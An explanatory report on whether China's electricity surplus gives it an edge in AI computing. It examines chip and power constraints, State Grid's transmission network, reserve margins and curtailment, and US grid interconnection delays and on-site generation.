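# Electricity and AI Computing in China: State Grid, the US Grid and the Chip Shortage

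## Why do people say that electricity gives China an edge in AI?

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and is adding power plants much faster, while American companies can wait years to connect a new data center to the grid. Many commentators conclude that China has an edge in artificial intelligence, since AI runs in data centers, which need electricity. Others reply that US export controls have left China short of advanced chips, and that spare power doesn't help AI without chips to use it.

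### Why AI needs both chips and power

Training an AI model and answering users' questions with it take an enormous amount of arithmetic. Many thousands of specialized chips work together in one data center to do it. *China’s electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) explains that these chips need electricity both for the calculations and for cooling. In the field, "compute" means the amount of calculation that a stock of chips can perform. A developer with more compute can train a stronger model or run more copies of the model it already has.

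Two units of electricity come up often in the dispute. A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which electricity is supplied or used. OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) describes one GW as roughly enough for a small American city. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures an amount of energy, and 1 GW running all year uses 8.76 TWh. China generated about 10,600 TWh in 2025, by Yew and Wen's figures, or 2.4 times the American total. A very large data center, using 1 GW all year, would consume less than a thousandth of China's output. But a country that generates plenty of electricity over the year may still be unable to supply another gigawatt to a particular site when demand peaks, such as on a hot August evening.

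Economists call the input in shortest supply the binding constraint, because only more of that input raises output. For AI the rule is simple. Usable compute is the smaller of two quantities: what the available chips can do, and what the available power can run. Suppose a country has N chips, each of which performs c calculations per second and draws w watts, cooling included, and suppose that P watts can reach its data centers. Then:

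usable compute = c × (the smaller of N and P/w)

In a hypothetical case where every chip draws 1 kilowatt, a million chips need 1 GW. Country A owns a million chips but can get only 0.6 GW to its data centers, so it can run only 600,000 of them, and buying more wouldn't increase its usable compute. Country B owns 300,000 of the same chips and has 5 GW available, so it can already run them all without more electricity. B has half of A's usable compute despite having more than eight times as much power.

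### State Grid and the export controls

State Grid Corporation of China, a state-owned company, delivers most of the power in China. According to Fortune's profile of the company, it serves more than 1.1 billion people in 26 provincial-level regions, which cover about 88 percent of the country's land area. A second state company, China Southern Power Grid, serves the far south. Both date from 2002, when the government broke up the State Power Corporation and gave its power stations to separate generating companies such as Huaneng, Datang and Huadian.

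State Grid therefore mainly carries and distributes electricity rather than producing it. Most of the spare power plants that commentators mention when discussing China belong to others, and State Grid delivers their output to customers. Over long distances it uses ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines, which carry very large amounts of power with low losses. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) reports that China had 43 UHV lines in service by July 2026 and that State Grid puts the transmission capacity between regions at more than 380 GW.

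Export controls are US and allied rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The US Commerce Department introduced the core rules on October 7, 2022, on national security grounds.

### Who makes the claim, and what they want

In August 2025 Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote on X after touring China's AI hubs that people there treated energy as a "solved problem". Ma told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that she was no energy expert and based her conclusion on meetings with insiders. David Fishman, who has tracked China's power sector for years, told Roytburg that people see energy this way because China has built power capacity ahead of demand for decades. He said China keeps at least twice the capacity it needs, though that figure deserves a closer look. As a result, he said, it treats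 data centers as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply", and idle coal plants could fill the gap if renewables fell behind.

Fishman's lesson for the United States was mainly about financing. American investors want returns within three to five years, but a power project can take a decade to build and pay off, and nobody will bear the risk for that long without public finance. Unlike most of the people who later took up the theme, neither Ma nor Fishman sells chips or runs AI data centers.

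The idea's catchphrase, the "electron gap", comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In a letter to the White House science office on October 27, 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane, wrote that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024, against 51 GW in the United States (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* (2025), published the same day, declared that "Electrons are the new oil". Lehane asked for a national target of 100 GW a year, about double the American pace of 2024 and less than a quarter of the Chinese one. He also wanted faster permits, quicker grid connections, and wider tax credits covering transformer factories, AI server production and AI data centers. OpenAI had a large stake in the government's answer, since Stargate, its data-center program, then had six announced US sites with nearly 7 GW of planned capacity and over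 $400 billion of investment due within three years.

The 429 GW is installed capacity, meaning the maximum output for which the plants are rated, whether or not they can reach it at a given hour. If they ran at full output all year, they would produce about 3,760 TWh, more than a third of all the electricity China generated in 2025. Real plants produce far less, and a solar farm produces nothing at night. The number shows that China builds impressively fast, but it is a poor measure of how much power a data center could count on.

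Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, said on the Moonshots podcast in January 2026 that on current trends China would "far exceed the rest of the world in AI compute", and that it would "figure out the chips", investingLive reported. He expected China to reach about three times US electricity output during 2026. That is higher than Yew and Wen's ratio of 2.4 for 2025 and closer to the ratio of installed capacity, which *Elon Musk* (2026), on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, gives as three to one.

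Musk is more careful than the headlines suggest in the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026). Musk said that electricity generation is the limiting factor and will be "for at least the next two years", but also predicted a "chip wall" unless Musk's own companies built a chip factory, so the limiting factor depends on the date. Musk's evidence came from the United States, where high-voltage lines run right past xAI's data center in Memphis but connecting to them takes a year, so xAI pieced together a gigawatt from gas turbines. Chinese experts also said that Musk was describing constraints in the United States more than comparing the two countries, according to investingLive. Musk has a commercial interest in the remedy proposed in the interview, which was to store power at night in large batteries and release it by day, because Tesla makes the batteries.

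Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, uses the claim for another purpose, to argue for selling its chips in China. In December 2025, he said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that China had "twice the amount of energy we have as a nation", while the United States was "generations ahead" on chips and should not concede the Chinese market (CSIS, *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI*, 2025). Nvidia had already fought the export controls under President Biden, according to Fortune (2026).

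In April 2026 Huang went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "When you have an abundance of energy, it makes up for chips." By this reasoning, a chip's efficiency, the work it does per watt, matters when power is scarce, but a country with plenty of power can get the same result by connecting more chips of an older type. The export controls would therefore do little to hold China back, while depriving Nvidia of a market and pushing Chinese developers towards the chips of its rival Huawei.

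This is partly true, as the invented countries above show. If B's chips do half as much work per kilowatt as A's, B needs 1.2 million chips and 1.2 GW to match the 600,000 chips that A has running. B has four times that much power but is 900,000 chips short. Cheap power removes the penalty for using inefficient chips, but somebody still has to manufacture the extra ones, and Patel repeatedly asked whether China can. He cited estimates that China produces about a tenth as much computing power as the United States has. Huang answered that China has plenty of chips.

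Patel's second reply was that if China has powered data centers standing empty, every chip sold to it adds directly to its compute. In theory, this seems to me the stronger of the two replies.

By that reasoning, a Chinese power surplus is a reason to keep the controls. The blogger TheZvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang "tries to have many things both ways", and the interview supports this. Huang called China's compute "enormous" and later said America had 100 times more than anywhere else in the world.

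CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* makes the most theoretical version of the claim. In it, Maryam Cope calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress". Cope starts from the end of Dennard scaling, which faltered in the mid-2000s. Until then, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltage, so chips got faster without getting much hotter. Under "Watt's Law", AI capability grows with available power multiplied by the efficiency of the whole system, which Cope would measure in tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) per joule. Cope grants that this is a rule of thumb, not a law of physics. It also covers only one side of the two-limit rule, because power times efficiency gives the compute that a country could run if it had enough chips.

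Cope considers it significant that ASML, whose machines print the finest transistors, warned investors in 2024 that energy use could limit AI training. But ASML's machines make chips more efficient, so a power shortage gives chipmakers a reason to buy them. Cope wants Washington to treat large AI data centers as strategic infrastructure and speed up grid connections. Unlike Huang, Cope would keep the export controls as "time-buying tools" alongside construction at home. CSIS states that no sponsor paid for the paper directly.

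In September 2026, Li and a colleague at Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, compared AI to a wooden barrel, which holds only as much as its shortest stave allows. They identified electricity as America's shortest stave, or binding constraint. The newspaper has an obvious interest in showing that China's centrally planned grid is better than America's patchwork. Still, its reporters conceded the US advantage in high-end chips, and China's AI has a binding constraint too.

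The Shanghai economist Andy Xie focuses on the price of electricity instead of the quantity. In *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, Xie (2026) argues that AI models are turning into a commodity like steel, so the cheapest supplier will win, and that electricity is the main cost. But electricity does not look like the main cost. Xie puts Chinese solar power at about two US cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a chip that draws 1 kilowatt all year would cost about $175 to run, and at five times that price it would cost under $900, while leading AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

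### The argument in three premises

Hardly any of these people maintain that China is ahead in compute today. Almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The claim is a forecast about who can grow faster, and it rests on three premises:

1. China has a large surplus of electricity that AI can use.
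2. The United States is short of power that it can deliver to data centers.
3. Power, more than chips, decides who can scale up AI.

People who make this argument talk mostly about the gap between the two power systems, but their conclusion depends at least as much on the premise about chips. Musk and Cope draw that premise largely from American experience, where companies can buy the best chips but struggle to power them. For China to gain from its surplus, power has to matter more than chips in China as well. If chips are the binding constraint there, the surplus is like country B's 5 GW, and the race depends on whether America ends its power shortage before China ends its chip shortage.

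A comparison in Li's article suggests that electricity has not been the deciding factor so far. Chinese computing centers used about 170 TWh in 2025, while American data centers used about 192 TWh in 2024, even though the US has a much smaller national electricity supply. China's lower use could reflect weaker demand or less investment as well as a lack of chips.

The main dissenters are the research group Epoch AI and Qingyuan Lin, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, also predicted that the United States would stay ahead. It put China's share of the world's compute at about 15 percent and predicted that the leading American company would have more compute than a Chinese national project with two-thirds of that share.

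## How much of China's electricity surplus can AI data centers use?

China's data centers used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government's energy regulator. That is an average of about 19 GW, and only 1.6 percent of the electricity China generated that year.

The capacity of new power plants far exceeds that figure. China added 543 GW in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026), including 315 GW of solar, 119 GW of wind and about 93 GW of coal and gas. The new coal and gas plants alone could power all the country's data centers more than four times over. Yew and Wen report that the government plans to add another 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That averages 300 GW a year, well below 2025's total, and construction has already slowed. The China Electricity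 Council, the industry association, expects about 400 GW of new capacity in 2026.

China's total electricity use also grows by about 5 percent, or 500 TWh, every year. *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (Zhao, Fan and Han, 2026) reports that Gao Xing, an analyst at China Securities, expects AI to add 50 to 100 TWh a year. AI would then account for a modest 10 to 20 percent of the growth that power companies have to meet anyway.

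### Why forecasts for 2030 differ so much

Projections of Chinese data centers' electricity use in 2030 range from under 280 TWh to 800 TWh. The lowest is from the International Energy Agency, whose *Energy demand from AI* projects a rise of about 175 TWh, or 170 percent, between 2024 and 2030. The Beijing Institute of Technology projects about 526 TWh, according to China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026). The NEA expects 800 TWh, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026), and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie projects 774 TWh.

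The forecasts differ partly because they start from different estimates of current use. The IEA's percentages imply that China's data centers used about 103 TWh in 2024. For 2025, the NEA gives 170 TWh, and Zhao and colleagues give 196 TWh. One year's growth can hardly explain that difference, so the forecasters are probably counting different things. Some estimates cover only the buildings that house servers, and others add telecom networks. A narrower official category, "internet data services", used 49.4 TWh in the first half of 2026, according to CCPIT's *Balancing green power, grid stability* (2026).

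The IEA's path also assumes slower growth, about 18 percent a year compared with about 36 percent for the NEA's. Electricity use at China's eight national computing hubs has grown even faster than the NEA's rate, by about 40 percent a year for three years. The main forecast from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is 500 TWh, with 700 TWh if AI grows explosively.

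The NEA's forecast of 800 TWh looks high next to the data centers that companies have announced. The consultancy Rystad Energy counts 32 GW of data center capacity at the end of 2025 and 28 GW more due by 2030 (Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues, *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*). It expects this 60 GW to use 289 TWh a year. If all 60 GW ran at full power all year, they would use about 526 TWh, or somewhat more if the capacity figures leave out cooling. The NEA's forecast therefore depends on many projects that nobody has announced. It is still useful as the hardest case for the surplus to meet. Demand would average 91 GW, 72 GW more than in 2025.

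### How much capacity is spare at the peak

Grid planners measure spare capacity with the reserve margin:

reserve margin = (capacity − peak demand) / peak demand

China had 4,040 GW of installed capacity at the end of June 2026, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). Mysteel's *China's summer power load hits record, coal still reigns despite falling share* (2026) reports that load peaked at a record 1,557 GW over the summer. Installed capacity therefore exceeded peak load by 159 percent.

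But almost half of the 4,040 GW is wind and solar, and much of that produces little or nothing on a still evening. Meeting peak demand depends on firm capacity, the part that the grid can count on at that hour. The government's target is for wind and solar to reach an average "reliable capacity value" of 8 percent by 2030. A planning director at the China Electricity Council called the targets challenging, so 8 percent is a generous estimate for today.

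The table combines that 8 percent with the capacity figures in Sxcoal's *China renewable energy capacity, output rise in H1*. The other percentages are rough assumptions, which allow for the thermal and nuclear units that are always under repair and for low rivers in dry summers.

| Source | Installed, June 2026 (GW) | Share counted as firm | Firm capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, gas and other fossil fuels | 1,520 | 90% | 1,368 |
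| Nuclear and biomass | 113 | 90% | 102 |
| Hydropower, including pumped storage | 454 | 60% | 272 |
| Wind and solar | 1,951 | 8% | 156 |
| Total | about 4,040 | | 1,898 |

On these assumptions, China had 341 GW more than it needed at the peak, a reserve margin of 22 percent. China has 153 GW of batteries and other new storage, according to CPNN's *China's new-type energy storage capacity up 61 pct* (2026). Counting half of that storage would raise the margin to 27 percent. Without counting any storage, a drought that cut hydropower to 40 percent would lower the margin to 16 percent.

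David Fishman puts China's reserve margin far higher, saying it has never fallen below 80 to 100 percent, according to Fortune (2025). That can only be a margin on installed capacity, because even if every coal, gas, nuclear, biomass and hydro plant in China ran at full output at the peak, the margin would be 34 percent.

China's recent power shortages also make it unlikely that the country had twice the firm capacity it needed. *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025) reports that a series of shortages in 2021 and 2022 set off the current construction boom. Sichuan and parts of Chongqing had rolling blackouts in 2022 and 2023, when extreme heat coincided with low rivers. Fishman himself told the business school CKGSB that China's grid is the largest and most robust in the world and "also constantly not enough".

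The system has coped better since. When load reached 1,550 GW in July 2026, the NEA said the system had not needed any demand response, in which large customers cut their use to relieve the grid.

China's electricity surplus is much larger over a whole year than in the worst hour. Its coal plants ran at 46 percent of their capacity in the first half of 2026, equivalent to 1,998 hours at full output, according to *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026). Running them at 60 percent would produce about 1,500 TWh more a year, nearly twice what the NEA forecasts all data centers will use in 2030. But it would also burn a lot more coal, and China's climate target for 2030 probably requires burning less.

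A data center could use much of that idle output if it could cut its demand in the few hours when supply is tightest. In August 2026, 11 computing centers in northern Hebei freed more than 100 megawatts (0.1 GW) within about ten minutes during an evening peak. The test is promising, but 100 megawatts is only a tenth of what one very large data center draws.

### What Goldman Sachs's 400 GW counts

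In a research note published on November 13, 2025, Hongcen Wei and colleagues at the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that China will have 400 GW of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what all the world's data centers will need. The 400 GW figure is the most quoted number in this debate.

*America Could Lose AI Race Against China Due To Power Crunch* (Cingari, 2025) reports that Goldman's note forecasts "effective" spare capacity equal to 25 percent of China's peak summer demand. This is in line with the 22 to 27 percent above and far from Fishman's figure. Accounts of the note usually omit the word "effective" and the percentage.

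They also tend to treat all 400 GW as available. Goldman describes a margin of 15 percent as critically tight, and by its figures 15 percent of China's peak demand is 240 GW. China would need to keep that much in reserve for breakdowns and heat waves. The remaining 160 GW could support about 139 GW of new load, because the new load would also need a 15 percent reserve. The full 400 GW would be more than three times the 120 GW that Goldman expects the world's data centers to need in 2030, but 139 GW is only slightly more.

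Goldman's forecast of demand already looks low. If 400 GW is 25 percent of peak demand in 2030, that peak is about 1,600 GW. China's demand came within 45 GW of that in summer 2026, and the record had risen by about 50 GW in a year. At that pace, the peak would be above 1,750 GW by 2030.

On the other hand, Qin and Shearer count 204 GW of coal plants under construction in mid-2026 and another 70 GW with permits. If developers finish them all by 2030 and retire few old ones, coal alone would add about 247 GW of firm capacity, while peak demand would grow by roughly 200 GW. The margin could well hold, mainly because China keeps building coal plants.

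### How the power reaches data centers

China built the UHV network to carry power from the north and west, which have its best wind and solar sites, to the east, where most of its people and factories are. One UHV line can carry up to 12 GW, against about 1 GW for an ordinary high-voltage line. The inter-regional network has a capacity of 380 GW, enough to carry about a quarter of China's peak demand.

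State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan ($574 billion) from 2026 to 2030, 40 percent more than in the previous five years, and to raise transmission capacity between regions and provinces by more than 30 percent, according to Guo's *China's State Grid to Invest Record USD574 Billion Over Next Five Years*. CPNN's *Electricity use soars in July* reports that it invested just over 310 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The plan requires an average of 400 billion yuan every six months, so State Grid will have to invest faster.

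The alternative is to move the computing to the power. Under "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a program launched in 2022, the government steers data centers towards the west, and new ones at the eight national hubs must get more than 80 percent of their electricity from green sources. An executive at a computing company told Zhao and colleagues that sending the data for training a large model from east to west over the network might take months, so companies sometimes ship hard drives instead. Answering users' questions is harder to move, because people expect an instant reply. But distance isn't always a problem. Ulanqab, a data center city in Inner Mongolia, is 300 kilometers from Beijing, and a signal takes 4.2 milliseconds to travel between them.

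The government's energy plan of June 2026 promotes "green direct connection", in which a wind or solar farm supplies a data center directly. Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, sees the plan as an attempt to use surplus wind and solar power in data centers. Ma writes in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) that the largest data center clusters are in regions that waste the most renewable power.

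One showcase is a cloud computing park in Zhongwei, in the western region of Ningxia. Datang, a state-owned power company, opened a 500-megawatt solar farm there in May 2026 and plans to add 1.5 GW of wind. Together they should cut the price of electricity to 0.36 yuan (about 5.4 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, a fifth below the local average. Investors bid up the shares of a Datang subsidiary so much that it warned them it had no such project "in actual operation".

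That price fits Fortune (2026), which reports that electricity costs as little as five cents in Ningxia and Gansu and 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai. It is well over twice the two cents that Andy Xie gave for Chinese solar power, but the electricity is still cheap compared with the chips it runs.

A company separate from State Grid operates the Mengxi grid in western Inner Mongolia. Zhao and colleagues put Ulanqab on that grid and credit the grid's flexible pricing with attracting data centers. The Horinger cluster very probably uses the Mengxi grid too, because it is in Hohhot, the regional capital, which borders Ulanqab. Commentators who credit State Grid with powering these two clusters are therefore likely wrong.

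### Wasted power and slow substations

Much of China's surplus electricity is generated in places or at times with too little demand. Qin and Shearer estimate that 360 TWh of wind and solar output, or 26.1 percent, was curtailed in the first half of 2026, meaning it was wasted because the grid could not carry or use it. That is more than twice what China's data centers used in all of 2025.

*Renewable curtailment* (Zimová, 2026) reports much lower official rates of 8.6 percent for solar and 9.1 percent for wind, which imply a loss of about 120 TWh. The higher estimate includes curtailment that the official statistics omit, but it comes from two research groups that favor a faster move to clean energy. The official rates may also be unreliable, since they are just below the government's cap of 10 percent and the NEA stopped publishing monthly figures by province in March. Even 120 TWh is more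 than data centers use in six months.

A data center's location determines whether it can use this power. Qin and Shearer put curtailment over the previous 12 months at 15 to 30 percent in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, and below 3 percent in eastern provinces such as Guangdong and Jiangsu. A data center in Ningxia could use some of the excess, but only when the sun shines or the wind blows. It would need batteries or coal power at other times.

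Some of the waste comes from market rules rather than a lack of transmission lines. In 2026 coal plants still have to sell electricity in advance under annual contracts, in an amount equal to 60 to 70 percent of their previous year's output. This gives them a reason to keep running when wind and solar power is plentiful. The government could change those rules without building anything.

Connecting data centers to the grid is a harder problem, because developers can build a large one in 8 to 24 months, while a substation takes three to five years to plan, approve and build. Wang Zesen, who works at the research institute of State Grid's company in northern Hebei, told Yicai Global that a connection at 220 kilovolts or above takes at least that long "even in the fastest case". But Fishman calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centers, according to Energy Connects' *China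 Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk*.

They may both be right about different places. Where the grid company has built ahead of demand, a new data center can connect quickly. That is no longer true in northern Hebei, where data centers already use more than 10 percent of the electricity, and close to 30 percent in the city of Zhangjiakou. In Datong, an old coal city in Shanxi, computing used over 6 TWh in 2025, about 40 percent more than the year before, and overtook the coal industry.

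Grid companies also struggle to know where to build. Zhao and colleagues report that some data centers reach 80 percent of their capacity immediately, while others stay at 10 to 20 percent for years. A substation built for a center that stays underused is largely wasted. Such a center already has its power, so something other than electricity supply is holding it back.

Rapid swings in demand add to the strain. The load of a data center with a gigawatt of AI servers can jump by 10 megawatts, or 1 percent, within a millisecond, which is too fast for a power plant to follow. The risk is greatest where wind and solar dominate, as in northern Hebei, because fewer heavy spinning generators are there to steady the grid.

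The national surplus is still large enough to cover the extra 72 GW in the NEA's forecast for 2030, provided that new plants keep up with the rest of the country's growth. If China kept the 15 percent reserve, its firm capacity in mid-2026 could have supported about 93 GW of extra load around the clock, or about 160 GW counting half the batteries. A drought would cut the figure with batteries to about 80 GW.

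China does have surplus electricity, but the usable amount is nearer 100 GW than the 2,500 GW that installed capacity suggests. Much of it is also unavailable to data centers that need a new substation, because they might not get power until around 2030 if work started today.

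## How far does the grid hold back AI in the United States?

American data centers wait for substations too. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, the wait for power can reach seven years, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. Waits are shorter in other regions, and some companies generate their own power instead of waiting.

### How a data center joins the grid

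Interconnection is the study, approval and construction that a data center or a power plant needs before it can join the grid. The steps are similar on every major American grid, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). For a large data center they are roughly as follows:

1. The developer asks for a certain amount of power at a certain site.
2. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new load added, to see which lines and transformers would overload.
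3. The developer receives an estimate of what the upgrades will cost, and either signs an agreement or withdraws.
4. The utility orders transformers and circuit breakers, then builds the substation and any new lines.
5. The utility energizes the site, sometimes with only part of the power at first.

Withdrawals cause much of the delay in the second step. Each study assumes that earlier projects will go ahead and that their upgrades will be in place. When one project drops out, engineers may have to redo the studies for those behind it. In an extreme case, a wind farm was already operating when a restudy raised its bill for upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million. Grid operators now study projects in groups, so that one withdrawal matters less.

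### Power plants and data centers wait in separate queues

The best-known figures on delays are for power plants. The median plant waited less than 20 months for interconnection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. The median wait reached 60 months in 2025, according to Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026). It may have peaked, since Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports a median of 4.8 years, or about 58 months, for plants that started operating in the first half of 2026.

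Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counts about 2,061 GW of plants and storage in this queue, far more than the capacity of all the country's existing plants. Most of these projects will never be built. The American Public Power Association reports that only 13 percent of the capacity developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025, and that developers had withdrawn 75 percent.

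A shorter queue isn't necessarily good news. PJM, the largest US grid operator, runs the grid from New Jersey to Chicago, including Northern Virginia. Its queue shrank from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026), partly because PJM had closed it to new requests while it worked through the backlog.

Data centers aren't in this queue, although delays to new power plants hurt them indirectly. Good national figures on data centers' own waiting times are hard to find. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) had to use the waiting times of power plants instead.

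Techstrong IT reports that data centers' requests for power stood at 1,066 GW in August 2026, equal to 83 percent of US utility-scale generating capacity, and that Wood Mackenzie expects utilities and grid operators to commit to only about 28 percent of the requested power, or roughly 300 GW. Wood Mackenzie also projects that all US data centers may reach 110 GW by 2030, according to Energy Connects' *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion*, so most of those commitments would lead to working data centers only after 2030, if at all.

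Requests for power overstate demand because making an unneeded request hurts a developer much less than losing a good site. Some developers ask several utilities to supply the same data center and plan to build wherever they get the best terms. Others apply before they have a customer. Long waits make the problem worse by giving developers a reason to apply early and submit more requests.

In Texas the requests come to about 474 GW, more than five times the record demand on the state's main grid. Oncor, the utility that serves Dallas, had 312 GW of these requests at the end of September but submitted only 45 GW for the state's first joint study, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The 2,061-Gigawatt Waiting Room* (2026). About 10 GW of the 45 GW already had power, and an audit in December will check whether the developers told the truth about the rest.

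### Equipment shortages and local opposition

Genuine projects still have to wait for equipment. Newkirk and colleagues report backlogs of several years for grid transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers, and of four to seven years for gas turbines, depending on the model. Turbine orders reached 51 GW in 2025, the most since 2000, according to S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026).

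Long-distance lines are even slower to build. The United States has built an average of 560 miles of high-voltage lines a year since 2020, down from more than 1,300 a year in the 2010s, as Hertz-Shargel and Seiple (2026) report in *Breaking the speed limit*, a Wood Mackenzie paper. They warn that developers who want guaranteed power from the grid may have to wait up to 10 years.

Local opposition now threatens even projects backed by big technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026). A developer that meets resistance in one place can go elsewhere, but it usually has to start again with a new request. In August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centers seeking to join the state's grid. The Joyce Foundation's *Fresh Coast Data Centers Bi Weekly Update* (2026) estimates that this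 paused a fifth of the national data center pipeline.

### The argument that power is the binding constraint

CSIS calls electricity "the binding constraint" on American computing capacity and says even advanced chips are a secondary concern. It first cites how much companies will pay to get power quickly. In Memphis, xAI rented mobile gas generators, which cost far more to run per unit of electricity than a large power plant.

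CSIS also points out that firm capacity in the United States has hardly grown since 2010, because wind and solar farms were replacing coal plants. Total installed capacity rose by 172 GW over the same period, to 1,318 GW in the latest count. PJM counts 84 percent of a coal plant's capacity as firm and only 13 percent of a solar farm's. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region.

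Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar complaint in late 2025. According to Rui Ma's newsletter, he said the company was short of power rather than AI chips, and that the chips would sit idle without "warm shells", or finished buildings with power. Microsoft was then like the invented country A, with more chips than it could run. But part of his complaint was about buildings, which take time to construct however much electricity is available.

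### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI argues in *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) that power will probably delay American data centers by months, not years. It says US electricity supply stayed flat for decades, but so did demand. If Americans had wanted much more power than the industry could build, prices should have risen, but inflation-adjusted prices barely moved in 20 years. The flat supply is therefore weak evidence of how fast the country could build if it tried.

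That is a good answer to the charts comparing American and Chinese electricity output since the 1980s, but it applies less well to current conditions, because prices have started to reflect scarcity. The cost of PJM's auction for guaranteed capacity rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year.

Epoch AI's main argument is that power is a small part of the cost of a leading AI data center, where the chips cost roughly ten times as much. At that ratio, tripling the price of power would raise the combined cost of chips and power by about 18 percent. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips would rather pay that than leave them idle.

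The money could buy several kinds of power supply. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030. Smaller turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50 percent more than the most efficient large ones, but they take 18 to 24 months from order to operation instead of 36 to 48. Solar farms built at the 2024 rate would add 200 GW in five years, enough for perhaps 40 GW of data centers. Epoch AI also expects data centers to free up tens of gigawatts by cutting their use at peak times.

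The cost argument works better for one company than for the whole industry. A rich developer can outbid a utility for a turbine, but if every developer does this, the price rises and the number of turbines stays the same until the factories expand. US customers provide only 20 to 40 percent of the big manufacturers' revenue, so their share of those 200 GW might be 40 to 80 GW, for all uses.

### Generating power on site

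The best evidence for Epoch AI's view is xAI, which used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). The Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, and xAI later installed 422 megawatts of turbines there. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in nearby neighborhoods.

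On-site generation has since spread to much larger projects. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses gas, and Meta's 2 GW data center in Louisiana will have two gas plants. Hertz-Shargel and Seiple count more than 90 GW of planned generation next to large customers. They doubt the approach will scale. Rapid swings in an AI data center's load can damage turbines, and the batteries that absorb those swings may wear out quickly. To be as reliable as the grid, a site also needs spare generators and gas pipelines.

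Newkirk and colleagues calculated when paying extra for speed makes sense. They compared solar panels with batteries, a private gas plant and a grid connection for a data center with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at more than 4,000 places across the country. To the cost of each option they added the value of the computing lost while waiting for it, at the $2.40 an hour for which an H100 rents:

speed-adjusted cost per kilowatt-hour = (cost of the power supply + rental value lost while waiting) / electricity delivered

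The grid is generally the cheapest option without the second term. Including that term makes solar and batteries cheapest in 85 percent of places, because they take two years to build, compared with about four for gas and two and a half to five for the grid. If gas took three years, solar would still be cheapest in 55 percent of places.

Solar power with batteries would cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in west Texas, compared with about 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. Each chip needs about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, so solar power would add roughly 21 cents per chip-hour. If a chip earns $2.40 an hour, running it one year earlier would cover the extra cost of solar power for about 11 years.

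This probably overstates the value of speed, because a developer facing a long wait can delay buying the chips. The study also assumes that land is easy to get, and its cheapest design uses some equipment that isn't yet on the market. In December 2025 Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center powered mainly by solar. Even with these caveats, the gap between 21 cents and $2.40 is so wide that an AI developer can afford very expensive electricity if it comes sooner.

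### Could flexible data centers free 76 GW?

The grid has plenty of unused capacity for most of the year because utilities build it to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. Researchers at Duke University estimated how much new load it could serve if data centers cut their use at those times. CFR's *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* presents their study as a challenge to the consensus that AI needs expensive new construction.

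The researchers took past hourly demand in each region and added a constant new load. Whenever the total exceeded the peak that the region had already met, the new load had to give way:

cut in a given hour = existing demand + new load − past peak (or zero, if that is negative)

If a region's past peak is 100 GW and existing demand in some hour is 97 GW, a new load of 5 GW would have to drop to 3 GW in that hour to stay within that peak. The researchers increased the new load until the cuts added up to 0.25 percent of the electricity it would otherwise use in a year. Across the regions, the new load came to 76 GW, or 126 GW with cuts of 1 percent.

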